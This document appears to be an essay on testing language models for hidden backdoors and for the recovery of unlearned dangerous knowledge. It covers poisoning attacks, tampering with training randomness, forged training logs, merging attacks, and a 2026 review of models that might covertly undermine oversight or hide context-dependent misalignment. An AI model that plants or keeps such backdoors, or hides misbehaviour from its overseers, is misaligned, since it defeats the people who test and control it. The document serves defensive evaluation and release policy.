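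These conclusions cover only published work. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found separate weaknesses, which prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency. As of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use.

### Attackers who can only poison the data

The constructions need an attacker who controls the random numbers or writes the weights directly. Many attackers can only add bad examples to the training data, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that these attackers can't hide a trigger rule in the same way. The model has to learn the rule from labelled examples through ordinary training, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too.

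Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When Kaneko used a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance.

The theorem is about reconstructing the rule, which is different from discovering that a backdoor exists. It also assumes the defender has inputs already labelled as triggering or not, which a tester looking for an unknown backdoor lacks. The theorem is more useful after an incident, when investigators have collected real triggered inputs. They could then train a model to recognise the rule, generate new triggers and try them on the cleaned model.

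### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since some backdoors can't be detected, Goldwasser and colleagues also look at ways to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it is there. One method is to make several copies of each input, add different random noise to each copy, and average the classifier's answers. If the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise, it barely affects the average, and the backdoor stops working. The proof needs no assumption about how the backdoor works inside the network.

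Defending a classifier by adding noise requires a limit on the size of the attacker's change. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can make a larger change, and adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate. The method is also hard to apply to text, where a trigger can be an entire phrase and there is no obvious equivalent of a small amount of noise.

Fine-tuning can fail completely. The same paper shows how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes its weights, whatever the training data. A tester would at least notice this, because the model couldn't learn anything else either. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor hidden from inspection can also survive ordinary training.

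The dummy-backdoor method and OrthoPurify also try to disable unknown backdoors, in larger models. But experiments on particular attacks can't guarantee that either method will work against an attacker who designs a backdoor to evade it.

The bank could also ask the company for a mathematical proof that it carried out the agreed training on the agreed data. To prevent the problem, the bank would also have to supply the random numbers used in training, or generate them jointly with the company so that neither could control them, because the company could plant the hidden backdoor by tampering with those numbers alone. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The approach also works only when the bank already knows how to train the model and is just renting computers, and a bank that hires an outside company usually wants its expertise as well.

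## How much proof to require before release

No test can rule out every hidden backdoor or remnant of dangerous knowledge, so somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on who can change the model after release and how much harm a mistake would do. A 1% chance of a backdoor might be acceptable in a model that suggests recipes, but not in one that can make payments from a company's bank account.

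Developers can set out their reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even if somebody tried to make it. In an argument from safeguards, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm and relies on filters, monitoring or refusals to prevent it. Removal supports an inability argument, but suppression is only another safeguard, and a developer who has shown only suppression should present it as one.

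### A model that users can only prompt

If users can't access the weights, the developer needs to show that a search of a stated size found no prompt that brings the behaviour back. Testers should search the complete product, including its tools, by rewording questions, optimising prompts and sampling repeatedly. They should run the same search on the original model and a password-locked model as positive controls, and on a reference model that was never trained on the behaviour.

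Even though customers can't fine-tune the model, the developer should also fine-tune a copy as a stand-in for testing prompts that nobody has tried yet. Che and colleagues found that tampering with a model took less computation than the best prompt searches. Fine-tuning also shows what a thief could recover from stolen weights.

The developer should not release the model if a prompt raises its score clearly above the never-trained model's. If the search finds nothing in the locked model, release should wait until the testers have a better search. If the knowledge returns only after fine-tuning, the developer can release the model, but has to keep the filters and can't claim that the knowledge is gone.

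A company that hosts its own model could reasonably argue that suppression and monitoring are enough. It can screen every conversation, close accounts, repair a faulty filter and withdraw the model. Retraining without the dangerous material would cost far more and might also remove legitimate knowledge of biology. Monitoring has also had some success. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

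But safeguards aren't always running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. During such a gap, only the model's own refusals and suppression block access to any dangerous knowledge left in the weights. A developer who relies on monitoring therefore has to prove that the monitoring works and covers every route to the model, including those used by staff and contractors.

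Monitoring also suits dangerous knowledge better than backdoors. A filter can recognise instructions for growing a virus, but code with a subtle security flaw looks like any other code, and an attacker needs to steal a password only once. A developer should not release a model that handles code, passwords or money if a known trigger still works even occasionally, or if the model relearns the backdoor in a relapse test faster than a clean model learns it. The developer can often avoid the problem by going back to the version saved before the poisoned fine-tuning.

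### A model that customers can fine-tune

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers without giving them the weights. Hossain and colleagues distinguish accidental from malicious tampering. Customers can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards even with harmless training data. A malicious customer can mix a small share of harmful examples into ordinary data, or write examples that teach harmful behaviour without alerting the company's screening software.

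If customers can fine-tune the model, the developer has to show that the training the service allows would not bring the behaviour back any sooner than it would teach it to a model that never had it. Testers need the held-out-facts test for knowledge and the retuning test for a known backdoor, and in both they need to compare the model with one never trained on that knowledge or backdoor. They should also train copies on the kind of harmless data that customers typically bring, and search all the settings the service offers. Any limit on training has to apply to a customer's total across jobs, because customers may be able to take a model they have already fine-tuned and train it further.

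If fine-tuning on harmless data brings the behaviour back, the developer should not offer fine-tuning, since customers will restore the behaviour without meaning to. The developer should also not release the model if it relearns the behaviour clearly faster than a reference model that was never trained on it.

Unlike a publisher of weights, the company runs the training, so it can add safety examples to a customer's data and test every fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. Hossain and colleagues point out that safety testing often covers only the original model, which can make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Testing each fine-tuned model on a fixed set of prompts and all known triggers would take little effort.

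### A model with published weights

With published weights, the attacker chooses the training data, settings and length, and nobody monitors what the model then does. Testers need everything from the previous case, and they also need to test the model with directions removed from its activations, with its weights rounded to four and eight bits, and with relevant documents in the prompt.

Besides comparing the cleaned model with one never trained on the subject, the developer should report how little data and computing time a successful attack needs. A cleaned model might relearn a subject no faster than a model that never knew it, and still relearn it in an afternoon if the subject is small and the documents are easy to find. It makes sense to compare the attack's requirements with what it would take to get the same ability elsewhere, for example from a public model that already has it.

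A developer should not publish a model if the removed capability can be recovered by any method that can't itself supply the answers, if the model has a head start over the reference model in relearning it, or if the people the developer is worried about could afford an attack that restores it. If the developer knows of a backdoor and still has a version of the model from before it was added, there is little reason to publish a repaired one.

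Some researchers would go further and accept only models that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues have the best evidence for this, because their models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning much longer than models protected only after training. Another argument is that training doesn't store each capability in separate weights, so the weights behind dangerous virology also support ordinary biology. Removing only the dangerous knowledge may require rebuilding much of the network, which could take almost as much work as retraining it.

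The case against this position is that "never learned" describes how a developer made a model, and models made that way vary a good deal. A model trained with Rathi and Radford's document filter was only slightly more resistant than one treated with RMU. A filtered model can still use dangerous documents that someone gives it, and if it is good enough at science, it may work out some of what it never read. Xiao and colleagues' relapse tests also showed that unlearning has improved since RMU. Filtering is still the best default for hazardous biology in published weights, but a filtered model should have to pass the same relapse tests as any other.

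### Proof from the training record

A different view is that developers should prove how they made a model instead of testing the result. Certified unlearning, the most rigorous version of this approach, guarantees that the cleaned model is statistically close to one retrained without the forget set, as measured by the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ that Hsu and colleagues examined.

The method is easiest to follow for a small model whose loss has a single minimum. After training, the weights $\theta$ sit at that minimum, where the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Let $g$ be the total gradient of the examples to be deleted. The gradients of the remaining examples must then add up to $-g$, so $\theta$ is slightly off the minimum for the remaining data. One corrective step brings it nearly there:

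$$\theta' = \theta + H^{-1}g,$$

where $H$ describes how the loss on the remaining data curves. Suppose the developer can prove that $\theta'$ is within a distance $\Delta$ of the weights that retraining would have produced. Random noise can hide a difference that small. If the developer adds noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

to every weight, the result is almost as likely to have come from the retrained model with the same noise. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, $\sigma$ is about 9.7 times $\Delta$.

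This guarantee is stronger than any that a test can give. Every attack, including fine-tuning, starts from the weights, so the guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented. With these values, an attack that works on the retrained model 1% of the time can work on the cleaned model at most about 1.65% of the time.

Nobody knows how to calculate a useful $\Delta$ for a large language model, because the model's loss has many minima and two training runs on the same data can end far apart. The noise is also a problem, because in a model with a billion weights it would move the weights, in total, about 300,000 times as far as the error it is meant to hide.

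Even a valid certificate would guarantee only that the cleaned model resembles one retrained without the removed data. That retrained model might still be unsafe, because it could learn the dangerous subject from the remaining documents. For a backdoor, the developer would have to know which examples the attacker had poisoned.

A developer who can't certify the unlearning might offer the training records as evidence. But as Thudi and colleagues pointed out, a dishonest developer can replace forbidden examples in the log with permitted ones, and no one can tell from the weights alone which data the developer used. Such forgery matters less for safety than for privacy, because identical weights are equally dangerous whatever their history.

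Developers can make a training record harder to fake by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the training data and its order before training starts. An auditor later picks stretches of the training at random, reruns them and compares the results with the record. Different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to accept small mismatches. A forger would exploit that tolerance, but fixing the order in advance prevents the forger from choosing substitute examples afterwards.

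Even an accurate training record can describe an unsafe model, because the data may contain poisoned or dangerous documents that the developer missed. O'Brien and colleagues' filter shows how an auditor might check for dangerous documents. They had a language model extract suspicious terms from 24,453 biology papers, then flagged every training document that contained at least two. The strictest version of the filter deleted all flagged documents, or 8.42% of the main training set. An auditor could easily repeat that search and ask biologists to read a sample of the documents that passed. But if the biologists read 3,000 documents and found nothing dangerous, up to one in 1,000 could still be dangerous, which would be hundreds of thousands of documents in a collection of hundreds of millions.

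Anyone who publishes a model's weights should provide both a record of the filtering and the results of a relapse test, because they catch different failures. The record can show that a developer skipped the filtering, and the test can reveal what the filter missed.

### What developers and reviewers asked for in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, several developers put the burden of proof on themselves, acting before their models were shown to be dangerous. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because, in words quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. A developer who has used unlearning should accept the same burden and keep the stricter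 safeguards until tests give good reason to relax them.

Pre-release testing has been weaker for models with published weights. Che and colleagues note that Meta reportedly didn't try tampering attacks before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3. Government researchers have pressed for more testing. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote both Che and colleagues' study and *Deep Ignorance*, and the Singapore Consensus calls for worst-case assessments that include malicious fine-tuning.

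The most detailed public exchange about missing capabilities and hidden behaviour in 2026 was between Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It concerned models in general rather than unlearning, but raised the same questions about evidence. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case about Claude Opus 4.6. METR had an unredacted copy of the report and found the evidence generally clear, though it wanted more analysis in places.

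METR (2026) was more critical in its review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal staff survey. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was unreliable, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Similarly, a developer can be right that a capability is missing without having provided enough evidence to show it.

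Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Three of its numbered claims bear directly on backdoors. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed. The other two are that the expected harm from undetected, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low too. The first claim supports much of the rest, because finding no hidden misbehaviour is good evidence only if hiding it would be difficult for the model. Anthropic lists as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

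In October, METR published its review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

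An inability argument based on a model's general weakness has to be made again for every stronger model. It also doesn't support a claim that cleaning has removed something, since a weak model would be just as harmless without the cleaning. Such an argument can soon need revising. In its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

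Anyone reading an outside review of a cleaned model also needs to know what evidence the reviewers saw and how much control the developer had over what they published. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. For the November review, METR had extensive private data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

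These requirements have little effect if a developer can release a model that fails them. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz relays, objects that version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may be sensible for risks that nobody can yet measure. But before running a removal test, a developer can easily write down what result would block release, and should do so.

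### An honest certificate

A certificate should let a reader see what the testers claim, how hard they tried and what they could have missed. This invented example is for a model that customers can fine-tune:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | In our tests, up to 50 million tokens of fine-tuning did not bring back a detectable share of the virology facts we removed from model X, version 4. |
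| Tests | We fine-tuned copies on 800 of the removed facts and, separately, on harmless text. We then tested them on 200 other removed facts, using four-option questions. The best score was 29%. |
| Budget | We tried 40 combinations of training settings for each kind of text, and chose the best on separate questions. |
| Controls | After the same search, a model that never learned the facts scored 27%, the original model 78%, and a copy in which RMU had only hidden the facts 71%. |
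| Residual risk | About a fifth of the knowledge could remain without our detecting it. We did not test longer training, laboratory skills or web search. |

The "fifth" comes from the number of questions. With 200 questions, the margin of error on the two-point gap between the cleaned model and the never-trained one is about nine points, so the true gap could be as much as 11 points, about a fifth of the original model's 51-point gap. A developer who wants to promise less residual knowledge has to test more facts.

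When a backdoor's trigger is unknown, the tester can honestly make only a narrower claim, such as "We planted 59 backdoors of six kinds in copies of the model, and our tests found 55 of them. The same tests found none in the model itself." The tester should describe the six kinds, because the result is only weak evidence about other kinds.

The certificate should also name whoever ran the tests and anyone who could have stopped its publication. It should disclose whether the developer used the same tests while cleaning the model, because if so, passing them would prove little.

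### When to test again

A certificate applies to one set of weights in one product. These changes call for new tests:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, even on harmless data | It can weaken whatever suppresses the behaviour | Prompt tests and known triggers, and relapse tests if others can train the new version |
| Merging with another model or adapter | The other weights may still contain the behaviour, or a new backdoor | All tests, after scanning the other model |
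| Quantisation | Rounding can cancel small changes made by unlearning | Prompt tests and known triggers at every level of compression on offer |
| New tools, such as web search | They can supply missing knowledge or the situation that triggers a backdoor | Tests of the complete product |
| Wider access, such as publishing the weights | The old claim may be too weak for the new users | All tests for the new type of access |

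Merging is easy to overlook because it needs no training. Users often average the weights of related models to combine their strengths, and one of those models may be the uncleaned original. Min and colleagues showed with their mixtures that this can bring a backdoor back.

A model needs some retesting even if nobody changes it, because researchers keep publishing new attacks. A model that passed in March may fail in September against a method that didn't exist in March. A hosted model therefore needs long follow-up, in which the developer can rerun the tests on a fixed schedule and add each new attack as it appears. If a date could be the trigger, testers can set the system clock forward instead of waiting for that date.
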